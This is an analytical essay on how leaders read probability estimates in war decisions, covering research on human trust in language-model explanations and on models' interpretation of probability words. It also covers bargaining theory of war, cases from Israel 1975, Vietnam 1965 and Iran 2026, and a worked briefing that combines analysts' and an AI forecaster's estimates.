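Leaders and their staffs will often see a written answer alongside the probability, and the answer's style can affect how much they trust it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with how likely people thought those answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately how likely the answers were to be right.

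Suppose a model's answers of a certain kind are right 60 percent of the time, but a long and fluent explanation leads an officer to expect 80 percent. If the break-even probability is 70 percent, the officer will recommend acting when the leader should hold back. The system's past scores are much better evidence of accuracy than the number of sources it cites, though a reader could easily take the 212 sources cited in the previous section's forecast about colds as a sign of accuracy.

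AI advice can also make people more confident in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked members of the public to plan events such as a staff retreat. In one experiment, 200 people could ask for a plan written by GPT-4. In another, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive AI advice or not. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan.

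People who used the AI's advice wrote more detailed plans, but they checked the advice poorly and missed key information. In the second experiment, receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. If a staff officer reacts the same way, the leader may mistake the AI's estimate and the officer's for two independent opinions. This is another reason for analysts to write down their own estimates before they see the system's figure.

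Planning a war is very different from planning a retreat, and the problem may be worse when tasks are harder. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2024 experiment in which people relied on AI more when a task was complex and uncertain, and were worse at judging when to rely on it. But in another study they cite, novices reported slowing down and thinking more analytically when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. Leaders may not have time to do this when they must decide within minutes.

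### How an AI summary can shift an estimate

A leader may never see the analysts' wording if an AI system has summarized their report. The system may turn "unlikely" into a percentage, or a percentage into "unlikely", and either conversion can change the estimate.

In August 2026, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* They asked each model ten times to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven probability phrases, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other phrases higher numbers.

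People's average figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, so the models' figures were modestly higher, by an average of roughly five points per word. The models may have raised the figures for negative words such as "unlikely" slightly more than those for positive ones, but the evidence for that is weak.

A difference of five percentage points can still change a decision. Suppose a leader should cancel the depot strike if the chance of retaliation is above 22 percent. The table shows two ways that difference could mislead the leader.

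| | Original estimate of retaliation | Word used | What the leader understands | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst writes the word and an AI system converts it to a number | 20% | "Unlikely" | 25% | Wrongly cancels the strike |
| An AI system makes the estimate and writes the word | 25% | "Unlikely" | 20% | Wrongly orders the strike |

The second row assumes that the system chooses words the same way it interprets them. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a suitable word, and then separately asking what number that word meant. On average, the second number was 4.5 points from the original for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Four smaller models did worse than the 25-point average error they would have had by always answering 50. An office that uses a small, cheap model to shorten reports could therefore lose most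 of the information in the reports' probabilities.

People and the models differed most on "possible", which people put at 37 percent on average and the models put at 51. Kent wanted analysts to use this word only for events whose odds they couldn't estimate. If an AI summary turns "retaliation is possible" into "about a 50 percent chance of retaliation", the leader receives a probability that no analyst gave.

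A model's own information about a subject can also affect how it interprets someone else's estimate. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that" followed by a claim, and asked how probable Maria thought the claim was. Whether the claim is true should not affect the answer, but for the six models that had agreed best with people, the average answer was 7 points higher when the claim was true than when it was false. For "possible", the difference was nearly 50 points. People showed a much smaller effect.

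The researchers also asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two nearly identical passages, each reporting that scientists considered a claim "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change. When the passage was about the false claim that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link".

Many readers would welcome that second headline, but the same tendency is dangerous in a warning. Suppose analysts have secret evidence that an attack is "probable", while everything in the model's training suggests it won't happen. If the model's summary calls the attack "possible", a reader may think the chance is about 37 percent, although Kent's table puts "probable" at 75 percent. A model could weaken a surprising warning without anyone deciding to, whereas someone chose to discard the 1941 warning about Hawaii. Petridis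 and colleagues tested 2024 models on isolated phrases, so their study doesn't show whether newer models still do this.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and people assigned different probabilities to 12 of 17 phrases. When they prompted GPT-4 in Chinese instead of English, its median probability changed by 10 points for "highly likely" and by 40 points for "we doubt". A staff that uses AI to translate foreign officials' statements should ask a human linguist about any phrase that expresses doubt.

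The simplest protection is to have the system copy the analysts' word and number exactly, and have a person check them against the original report. If the report contains only a word, the summary should keep that word. Giving the system the official probability yardstick might also help, but none of these studies tested it.

### Five likely misreadings

1. *Mistaking a score for a frequency.* A leader who hears that an image classifier is "90 percent" sure may assume that nine out of ten such buildings hold launchers, when the true figure in the previous section's example was about 8 percent. The evidence that leaders would make this mistake is indirect and comes from research on base-rate neglect, which did not involve AI scores.

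2. *Mistaking likelihood for confidence.* James Clapper mixed the two when he spoke about Abbottabad, and Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study suggesting that people may also confuse them when listening to someone else. The West Point experiment used "confidence" for a third thing, how well someone had tested the adviser. Instead of "The system is 70 percent confident of retaliation", a briefer should say, "The system puts the chance of retaliation at 70 percent."

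3. *Treating decimals as a sign of rigor.* An AI system can easily produce a figure such as 63.7 percent. The 2017 test of numerical odds found no illusion of rigor, but its figures came from human analysts, so it doesn't settle how people would react to a decimal from a machine. Rounding to 65 percent is a cheap precaution unless the break-even probability is very close.

4. *Treating the machine as neutral.* Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI could return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". This is an opinion article, but the danger is plausible. A leader who asks "How likely is it that a firm strike will deter them?" has already suggested an answer. In the West Point study, more of the young public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, by 27 percentage points. Among cadets,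 those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points. These answers concern accuracy and not neutrality, but they suggest that many people would be slow to challenge a machine. Someone who doesn't know what the leader wants should write the question.

5. *Dismissing a figure because it comes from a machine.* The British officials held AI to a stricter standard than other sources. That is a mistake only if they would have accepted the same figure from a person with the same record and the same information. The West Point experiment gives little sign of such a prejudice, since the AI label made almost no difference to how often cadets changed their answers.

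### What this implies for a head of government

The findings about wording probably apply to leaders most directly. If an AI summary changes 20 percent to 25 percent, even an experienced, skeptical leader receives the wrong figure.

It is much harder to predict how far a leader would trust the figure. The British officials tended to trust too little, while the members of the public often followed wrong advice. Leaders resemble the officials in their experience of government and may resemble the public in their knowledge of AI. According to Hughes and colleagues, Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, the prime minister during the pandemic, had struggled with key terms, statistics and charts. The cadets are a poor guide to how leaders would behave because they were about 22, had studied AI and were looking at the aircraft themselves, whereas a leader usually sees only what the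 staff have selected.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a leader also has a stake in the answer. A leader who wants to strike could cite a high AI probability as objective proof and dismiss a low one as a machine's guess. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, Pete Hegseth similarly used the DIA's "low confidence" rating to dismiss its assessment. A leader can make this harder by using the system's record to decide how much weight to give its figure before seeing it.

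Researchers could test much of this without a head of government. They could give former ministers and senior officials the same crisis report, but randomly vary whether the estimate of a strike's chance of success comes from an analyst or an AI system, and whether it is written as "likely", "65 percent" or "64.8 percent". Each participant would choose whether to strike and then explain what the estimate meant, which would show whether they had misread it or had understood it but not believed it.

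## Whether calibrated estimates would restrain optimism about war

Some scholars would expect fewer wars if leaders received accurate probabilities, understood them and believed them. These scholars think governments often fight when each side rates its own chances so highly that they can't both be right, which specialists call *mutual optimism*. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. In 2004 the political scientist Dominic Johnson traced much of this disagreement to people's tendency to overrate their own abilities and prospects.

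### How optimism prevents a settlement

Suppose two countries dispute a province that they could divide and that each values at 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Country A puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, so it expects a war to be worth 70 − 10 = 60 and won't settle for less. Country B puts its own chance at 60 percent and demands 50. Their demands total 110, but the province is worth only 100, so they can't settle.

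Now suppose both receive accurate estimates, 55 percent for A and 45 percent for B. A demands 45 and B demands 35, a total of 80. Any division that gives A between 45 and 65 is better for both than fighting.

A settlement exists when the two estimates add up to no more than 100 percent plus both sides' costs, here 120 percent. The estimates can therefore be somewhat too high without causing a war. It may also be enough for only one side to correct its estimate. If A lowers its estimate from 70 to 55 percent and B stays at 60, A demands 45 percent and B demands 50, so they can settle.

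The settlement requires only that the estimates be compatible. If both sides wrongly believed that A had an 80 percent chance of winning, A would demand 70 and B would demand 10, so they could still agree. Accuracy helps to prevent war mainly because two governments that judge the odds accurately will roughly agree on them.

### How overconfident officials are

Friedman's survey of officials from NATO allies and partners, described in the first section, is the largest public test of how well such officials judge uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials studying at NATO's own college and at one military institution each in Canada, Norway and the United States. In most classes, more than 90 percent of the students took part.

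In the detailed results, statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time (close to the figure in the first section), and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. The first error is 33 points and the second is 22, so officials were more prone to *false positives*, believing false statements more readily than they rejected true ones. Even when they claimed complete certainty, answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

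The survey's wording might have caused this tendency, so Friedman gave some officials a question and others its opposite. For example, half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them.

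Friedman suggests that this lean may contribute to mutual optimism, because mutual optimism requires at least one side to overrate its chances. If two governments each asked "Will we win?" and leaned as the officials did in the province example, their estimates would add up to 110 percent. They could still settle, because their costs allow a total of 120. The lean would prevent a settlement only if fighting cost the two sides less than 10 between them. Governments may well lean further when they judge their own armies, but answers about Boko Haram can't show how much further.

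About two minutes of training improved officials' estimates. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group read that earlier participants had been overconfident and looked at a graph of those participants' errors. The group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). Becoming less certain accounted for 91 percent of the improvement. But the trained officials would have done better, scoring 0.25, if they had answered 50 percent every time. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts, because each official took only one survey.

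The survey captured only quick answers, and most of its questions were about present facts. Overconfidence was greater on the questions about future events, though those may have been harder. Friedman acknowledges that group deliberation could reduce or worsen such errors, and that the findings may not apply to countries such as China, which don't send officials to these colleges. The survey shows that many officials are overconfident, but it doesn't show that their overconfidence causes wars.

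### Wars that accurate odds would not prevent

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. He argued that even leaders who make no mistakes about probability can end up fighting. One reason is that governments have private information, such as how much loss they would tolerate, and an incentive to lie about it.

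Suppose A and B agree that A has a 55 percent chance of winning, so that a war is worth 45 to A. But A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 5, which would make a war worth 40 to B, or 25, which would make it worth 20. A can demand 60 of the province, which B would accept in either case, or 80, which B would accept only if its costs are high.

If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's costs are high, demanding 80 is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 45 = 66 on average. That is better than a safe 60, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 40 percent chance of war, even if its estimates are perfectly calibrated. B could announce that its costs are low, but it would say the same if they were high.

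Another reason is that a government can't always bind itself to keep a promise. Suppose B is rearming, and A's chance of winning will fall from 55 to 25 percent in five years. B could then get 75 − 10 = 65 by fighting, so it would leave A no more than 35. If A fights now, it can expect 45. B would promise A more than 45 forever, but nothing would stop B from breaking the promise once it was stronger. An accurate forecast makes this problem worse, because A might have settled if it hadn't noticed that B was growing stronger.

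### When better odds make war more likely

Calibration raises estimates that are too low as well as lowering those that are too high. The Canadian intelligence analysts described earlier, for instance, were underconfident.

Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning, but its cautious staff put it at 50, while B puts its own chance at 45. A demands 40 percent of the province and B demands 35, so they settle easily. If A then learns its true chance from an accurate system, it raises its demand to 70. The two demands now total 105 percent, so they can't settle. If B sees and believes the same estimate, it lowers its demand to 10 and a settlement is possible again, but B has to give up most of the province, so its leader may prefer to doubt the system.

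Correcting a weak country's pessimism can have the same effect. The officials Friedman studied assigned a 10 percent chance to statements that were true 32 percent of the time. If a weak country raises its estimate of its chance of winning from 10 to 32 percent while its rival's estimate stays at 90, their combined demands rise from 80 to 102, with the weak country demanding 22 and its rival 80.

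Calibrated estimates restrain a government that had overestimated its chances in a war. They may also make a government that had underestimated its chances more willing to fight, which could end a peace that depended on its timidity.

### Israel in 1975: "a small difference"

All of these arguments assume that leaders act on the odds they receive. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tested this assumption almost by accident.

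The surprise attack that began the 1973 war had badly shaken Israel's confidence in its intelligence services. In early 1975 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, was trying to negotiate an agreement between Israel and Egypt. He passed on a CIA judgment that the region would face dire consequences if the talks failed. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was skeptical and wanted his own analysis. Zvi Lanir, who ran the ministry's new research center, and Kahneman saw a chance to give Allon probabilities instead of an essay.

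As Lanir and Kahneman (2006) describe in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, they listed 22 events that might seriously worry a leader, such as an all-out war with Syria or the loss of Iranian oil. Interviewers then questioned 19 intelligence analysts, academics and ministry staff for about three hours each. The experts judged how likely each event was to happen by the end of the year, both if the talks succeeded and if they failed for various reasons. The report was under 2,000 words and was ready within about a week.

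The experts thought that failure of the talks would make war more likely, though still not very likely. The ministry's director-general replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman were shocked, because adding 10 points to the probability of an all-out war adds a great deal of expected harm. If such a war counted as a loss of 1,000, the increase would add 100 to the expected loss, which might justify a large concession in the talks.

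In *The Undoing Project*, Lewis (2016) attributes the remark to Allon and quotes Kahneman's conclusion that "No one ever made a decision because of a number. They need a story." Lanir and Kahneman's own account is the better source for who made the remark. There, Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting" but said the report had been unusually helpful because a few of its judgments and arguments surprised him and made him think harder.

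The case is weaker evidence against giving leaders numerical probabilities than Kahneman's remark suggests, because these estimates were poor. When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report three decades later, they found its conditional probabilities "profoundly flawed". The experts had said that the failure of the talks would raise the chance of war but not the chance that the governments of Jordan or Saudi Arabia would fall, though they would surely have agreed that a war could bring down fragile governments. They seem to have judged only the direct effects of failure, which is an easier question than the one the interviewers had asked. The figures were also implausibly close to 50 percent.

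The director-general didn't know any of this, so his reaction still shows how little a sincere figure can mean to a senior official. But the case can't show how Allon would have treated odds from a source with a proven record. His reaction also suggests a remedy, which is to ask leaders for their own estimates first and then draw attention to the figures that differ most.

### Vietnam in 1965: worth it even if it failed

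McGeorge Bundy, who had stayed on as President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, visited South Vietnam in February 1965 and recommended sustained bombing of the North. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, he warned that without new American action, defeat "appears inevitable", probably within the next year or so.

In an annex reproduced in *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, Bundy (1965) wrote that nobody could accurately estimate the odds that bombing would change the course of the war, but that "they may be somewhere between 25% and 75%". He added that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it." He argued that bombing would at least answer the charge that the United States had not done all it could, and would increase the penalty for waging guerrilla wars elsewhere. In a memorandum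 of 16 February, Bundy referred to Johnson's "own decision to order continuing action". The bombing campaign began in March.

Johnson received an honest numerical estimate, but Bundy's next sentence made it irrelevant by implying that even failure would be a gain. The break-even rule assumes that failure is a loss. If failure is a small gain, acting is better than not acting at any probability of success. Suppose success was worth 20 and failure 2, compared with 0 for not bombing. Bombing would then be worth 6.5 at a 25 percent chance of success and 15.5 at 75 percent, so even a perfectly calibrated estimate would not have changed the recommendation.

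The important mistake was probably the value assigned to failure. Bundy did warn of higher American casualties and a long struggle. But if bombing failed, Johnson would have to choose between accepting defeat after a public commitment and sending more troops. Suppose this made failure a loss of 30. Bombing would then break even at a 60 percent chance of success, and would be worth −17.5 at 25 percent and 7.5 at 75 percent. Johnson would have needed a narrower range than Bundy could give him, which would have been a reason to hesitate. A better estimate of the odds could have helped only after someone had challenged the claim that failure was acceptable.

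### Iran in 2026: warnings in words

The decision to attack Iran in February 2026 is the most recent case, and reporters have already reconstructed much of it from anonymous interviews. The fullest account is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns*, a reprinted New York Times story. On 11 February, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told President Trump and his advisers in the White House Situation Room that Iran was ripe for regime change. His team described conditions that pointed to almost certain victory. They said Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and that there was minimal chance Iran would attack American interests in neighboring countries. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me."

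American analysts worked overnight and divided the Israeli plan into four parts. They judged that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbors. But they thought the other two parts, a popular uprising and a new secular government, were detached from reality. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, called the regime-change scenarios "farcical", but added that regime change could still happen. Trump said regime change would be "their problem" and that his decision would not depend on it.

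Others made similar judgments. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) reports that before the war, the National Intelligence Council concluded that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to produce a new government. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* notes that the CIA had also considered that hardliners from Iran's Revolutionary Guard might replace Khamenei, though the agency apparently did not treat any outcome as certain. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned Trump that the war would drain weapons stocks and that securing the Strait of Hormuz would be enormously difficult. *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), another New York Times story, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that participants in years of government war games had repeatedly concluded that Iran would close the strait.

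None of these accounts gives a percentage for the chance of success. The only percentage in the press coverage comes from The Daily Beast, which quoted someone who put a "90 percent chance" on something, apparently military action rather than its success. The table shows how officials reportedly expressed their judgments.

| Who | What they were judging | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu's team | Iranian attacks on US interests nearby | "Minimal" chance |
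| Tulsi Gabbard, director of national intelligence | Iran closing the strait | "Likely" or "might", depending on the report |
| National Intelligence Council | A new government after a war | Not likely |
| Ratcliffe | Israel's regime-change scenarios | "Farcical" |
| Trump's briefers | The operation as a whole | "High-risk, high-reward" |
| Vice President JD Vance, in public | A war lasting years with no end in sight | "No chance" |

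Gabbard's warning, as reported, lacked a calibrated estimate. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had asked her whether a full-scale attack was the right move. Two newspapers summarized the story differently. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) reports her saying that Iran "would likely" move to close the Strait of Hormuz, while the Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* says only that it "might".

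Suppose a leader values destroying Iran's missiles at 40 and counts a long closure of the strait as a loss of 100. The attack is then worth making only if the chance of closure is below 40 percent. "Likely" means more than 40 percent on both official scales, but "might" could mean almost any probability.

The briefings also mixed warnings with encouragement. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported that Trump heard about both the risk of major American casualties and the prospect of a historic shift in the Middle East. An official quoted in The Citizen's *Ahead of strikes, Trump was told Iran attack is high risk* said that briefers described a once-in-a-generation opportunity. The Jerusalem Post adds that Caine and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, repeatedly said they could manage any complications. This is somewhat at odds with Caine's warnings in the Irish Times account, but he may have said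 both. In that account, when Caine raised a difficulty and then mentioned a strength, Trump seemed to think the strength canceled the difficulty.

Trump also relied on his own record. The commentator Tucker Carlson asked him how he knew a war would be all right, and he answered, "Because it always is." American forces had captured Venezuela's president in January without losing anyone, and Iran had responded weakly to the strikes of June 2025. But a leader whose operations each had a 70 percent chance of success would succeed three times in a row about a third of the time. At the final meeting on 26 February, Vance called the war a bad idea but promised his support, and everyone deferred to the president's instincts. Trump gave the order the next day.

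### The administration's account

The White House rejects the claim that it was unprepared. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt said in Fox News' *Hegseth takes aim at CNN's Iran coverage* that Trump "was fully briefed" on a possible closure, and that destroying Iran's navy, missiles and drone production was meant to prevent one. Another spokesperson said Trump knew Iran would try to stop shipping and had acted to destroy more than 40 mine-laying vessels, according to a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Iran instead relied mainly on missiles and drones fired from the shore.

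The White House justified attacking Iran by citing "the president's feeling, based on fact" that Iran posed an imminent threat (Kellman and Amiri, 2026, *Former Trump official on White House's 'challenge' with standard practice*). Leavitt also said she "had a good feeling" that Iran was going to strike, according to NOTUS's *Trump 'Had a Feeling, Based on Fact'*. But administration officials told congressional staff that intelligence did not suggest Iran was preparing to strike first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Israel was going to attack anyway, and that American casualties would be higher if the United States waited for Iran to retaliate. If so, waiting would itself have led to losses, and the attack could be worthwhile with a lower chance of success. Trump denied that Israel had forced him to attack.

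### What the Iran case shows about numbers

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that the warnings reached Trump but that people who made action sound easy swayed him more. It rejects the more sympathetic reading, that he faced real disagreement and made a defensible choice, because most senior security officials had flatly dismissed regime change. That argument is convincing about regime change but less so about the strait, since the military leaders who warned of trouble there also reportedly said they could handle it.

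At least three explanations fit the reports. Trump may have been too optimistic, as when he assumed that Iran would capitulate before closing the strait. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Iran Strike Would Be ‘Easily Won’ But Wants Deal* (2026) shows that he was similarly confident four days before the war. He may have understood the danger and accepted it, since he said publicly that American lives might be lost. Or he may have feared that Iran would become harder to attack. Netanyahu had argued that delay would give Iran time to build more missiles and shield its nuclear program, the same reasoning that leads country A to fight before B has rearmed.

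The war's outcome doesn't settle which explanation is right. In August, Ynet reported that 18 American service members and an estimated 3,000 Iranians had been killed in a war that Trump had said would end within six weeks. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that by 4 December, tankers were still coming under attack in the strait and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. Khamenei's son had succeeded him. This supports the officials who doubted that the government would fall, but a reasonable gamble can also end badly.

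The case shows that a president can hear clear verbal warnings and still go to war. Apparently nobody gave Trump a number, so the case doesn't show that he would have ignored one. In the experiment described earlier, numerical odds lowered officers' support for a risky hostage rescue, so a figure might have had some effect. But Trump had already set aside a word as blunt as "farcical", and 5 percent would hardly have been clearer. A number would have been more useful for the strait, where the warnings were vague enough for him to believe the risk was small.

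### Which wars an AI estimate could affect

AI systems now forecast public events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. If they could estimate the odds of war equally well, which has not been shown, the effect would depend on why the two sides were about to fight.

| Reason for war | What an accurate estimate could do |
|---|---|
| Both sides overrate their chances | Make a settlement possible, if either side lowers its estimate enough |
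| One side hides its strength or its willingness to fight | Help only if the evidence can be found |
| One side expects to grow weaker | Nothing, or make it attack sooner |
| A leader knowingly accepts the risk | Show how large the risk is |
| A leader thinks the war is worth fighting even if it fails | Nothing |
| A strong side has underrated its chances | Encourage it to demand more |

An AI system has one possible advantage over a government's own staff: both sides could ask it the same question and, if they believed the answer, would have compatible estimates. But each government would want to add its secret evidence, and the answers would then diverge. A government would also want its rival to know if the system gave it a 70 percent chance of winning, but would keep an estimate of 30 percent secret. Rivals would therefore distrust any favorable figure the other side disclosed, particularly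 if that side had built the system.

Even a private estimate could prevent a war by restraining an overconfident leader, because correcting one side's optimism is sometimes enough. This seems the most realistic hope, but it requires a leader who wants to know the odds, and an AI system can't create that desire.

### What would show that it had worked

Counting wars won't show whether AI estimates prevented any. If the estimates halved the share of crises that end in war, from 10 to 5 percent, researchers would need roughly 430 crises with the estimates and 430 without, assigned at random, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

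Exercises could provide evidence much sooner. Researchers could have pairs of teams, made up of former officials, bargain over the same invented crisis. In some pairs neither team would get an estimate, in others only one team would get an accurate estimate, and in the rest both teams would get the same accurate estimate. If mutual optimism causes wars, the pairs with a shared estimate should settle more often. The exercise should also include crises in which the stronger side starts out too pessimistic, to test whether an accurate estimate makes it more aggressive.

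The best evidence of restraint in a real decision would be a record written at the time. Before seeing the system's figure, the leader would write down their own estimate of the chance of success and the lowest chance at which they would attack. Suppose a leader wrote 75 percent and 60 percent, then saw a figure of 45 percent and called off the attack. That would be good evidence that the figure restrained them, provided that no other change that week, such as an ally withdrawing its support, could explain the decision. If the leader instead lowered the threshold to 40 percent and attacked, the figure would not have restrained them.

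## A worked briefing, and keeping score afterwards

The invented strike on the missile depot shows how a staff might use this advice in a briefing. As before, the leader values success at 20 and failure at minus 30, so the strike is worth ordering only if its chance of success is above 60 percent.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

The staff replace "Will the strike succeed?", which is too vague to score, with "If our aircraft strike the depot before dawn on 12 March, will they destroy at least ten of the twelve missiles we think it holds?" An empty depot counts as a failure. Damage assessors who took no part in the planning will decide the answer by 12 April. Nesta, a British innovation foundation that has run a crowd forecasting challenge, lists a clear means of verification among its top tips for forecasting questions.

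If the leader calls off the strike, nobody can answer this question. So the staff add two questions they may be able to answer either way: whether the missiles are in the depot on 11 March, and whether the enemy moves any of them in the following week.

### Recording estimates before the discussion

The staff first write down the base rate. Air forces destroyed the contents of 22 of 40 similar depots, or 55 percent. Each analyst then writes down a probability and the main reason for it before hearing from anyone else, because analysts who hear an earlier opinion may repeat its mistake.

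An informant has reported that trucks left the depot one night last week. The first analyst thinks they carried missiles and writes 35 percent. The second can't tell and writes 50. The third thinks they carried fuel and writes 65. Their average is 50 percent. Jackisch proposes starting from the base rate and letting analytic confidence determine how far to move towards the analysts' view. Here that would give a figure between 50 and 55 percent. Any figure in that range is below the threshold.

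The staff also run an AI forecasting system on a secure network. The informant's report is too sensitive to enter, so the system produces its estimate of 70 percent without it.

### How much weight to give the machine

If the machine's estimate has weight *w* and the analysts' average has weight 1 − *w*, the combined estimate is 50 + 20*w* percent.

| Machine's share of the weight | Combined estimate | Value of striking |
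|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −5 |
| One quarter (the same as each analyst) | 55% | −2.5 |
| One half (the same as all three analysts together) | 60% | 0 |
| Three quarters | 65% | 2.5 |

The decision now depends on how far the leader trusts the machine, so the staff have to say so.

Past scores can help to set the weight. Suppose the analysts' average and the machine have both forecast the same past questions. Call their Brier scores *H* and *M*. For each question, multiply the analysts' error by the machine's error, and call the average of these products *C*. The weight that would have given the combined forecasts the best score is

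*w* = (*H* − *C*) / (*H* + *M* − 2*C*).

If the two records are equally good, the machine's weight is one half and this strike is exactly at break-even. If *H* is 0.16, *M* is 0.18 and *C* is 0.14, the machine's weight is one third, the estimate is 57 percent and the leader holds back. If *H* is 0.18 and *M* is 0.16, with *C* unchanged, the machine's weight is two thirds, the estimate is 63 percent and the leader strikes.

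A difference of 0.02 in the scores therefore reverses the decision, and detecting so small a difference requires a long record. If the gap between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, the staff would need about 800 shared questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.02.

*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) weighted 694,442 forecasts from the IARPA tournament by each forecaster's record. The weight for accuracy was ten times as large for the most accurate forecaster as for the least accurate, and people who updated often also got more weight. After being adjusted away from 50 percent, the weighted averages predicted events better than several more elaborate statistical models. But all of these forecasters were people, and few governments have a long record of analysts and an AI system answering the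 same questions.

Without such a record, there are two reasons to give the machine's forecast less than half the weight here. The machine didn't have the informant's report, and the question is conditional. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

The staff can check how much the report missing from the machine's data matters by asking the analysts what probability they would have given without it. If they would also have said 70 percent, the machine's estimate adds no new information, and the staff should keep the estimate at 50 percent. If they would still have said 50 percent, the gap comes from how the other evidence was weighed, and the staff should give the machine's estimate some weight.

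Adding more AI systems does not reliably help. Wilson reports that in the Metaculus tournament of summer 2026, the ten best AI systems almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 systems finished 12.08 points per question behind them.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that needs no weights. One person and an AI system decide independently. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Across six datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments.

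The rule suits an office with thousands of cases better than a leader with one. At a threshold of 60 percent, the estimates from the machine and the third analyst support the strike, and those from the other two analysts weigh against it. If the staff picked the first analyst and the tiebreaker at random, they would recommend the strike two times out of three, even though most of the analysts oppose it. With only three analysts, the staff can ask them all.

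### The note, in under 100 words

The staff decide to count the machine as a fourth analyst, and write:

> A strike tonight has about a 55 percent chance of destroying at least ten of the twelve missiles. You set 60 percent as the minimum. Our confidence is low because we rely on one informant. Three analysts gave 35, 50 and 65 percent; they disagree about whether the missiles are still there. An AI system that did not see the informant's report gave 70. Without the AI's estimate, our figure is 50. If you give the AI more weight than the three analysts combined, the figure exceeds 60. Thursday's satellite photographs could move our estimate to 30 or 80.

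This shows the leader what the machine contributed and how much the decision depends on trusting it. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 policy experts and former analysts about forecasts pooled from many officials. Nearly all of them said that analysts who disagree with such a forecast should explain why, and the same seems right for an AI forecast.

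The briefer then asks the leader to repeat back what they heard. If the photographs are equally likely to move the estimate to 30 or 80 percent, waiting for them is worth 5 before subtracting any harm from the delay, so the leader has a good reason to wait until Thursday.

A careless staff could turn the same evidence into this:

> Our analysts, supported by a state-of-the-art AI model, have 70 percent confidence that a strike is likely to succeed. There is a serious possibility that some missiles have been moved. Estimates varied, and further intelligence is expected.

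| Words in the bad note | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "Our analysts, supported by" | The 70 percent came from the machine alone, and no analyst went above 65. |
| "State-of-the-art" | This is praise. The leader needs to know what the system saw and how accurate it has been. |
| "70 percent confidence" | The writer has mixed up likelihood and confidence. |
| "Likely to succeed" | "Likely" covers figures on both sides of the 60 percent threshold, and the writer hasn't defined success. |
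| "A serious possibility" | Readers have taken this phrase to mean anything from about 20 to 95 percent. |
| "Estimates varied" | The leader can't tell that two of the three analysts were below the threshold. |
| "Further intelligence is expected" | The writer doesn't say when it will arrive or how far it could move the estimate. |

### Logging the estimate and drawing the chart

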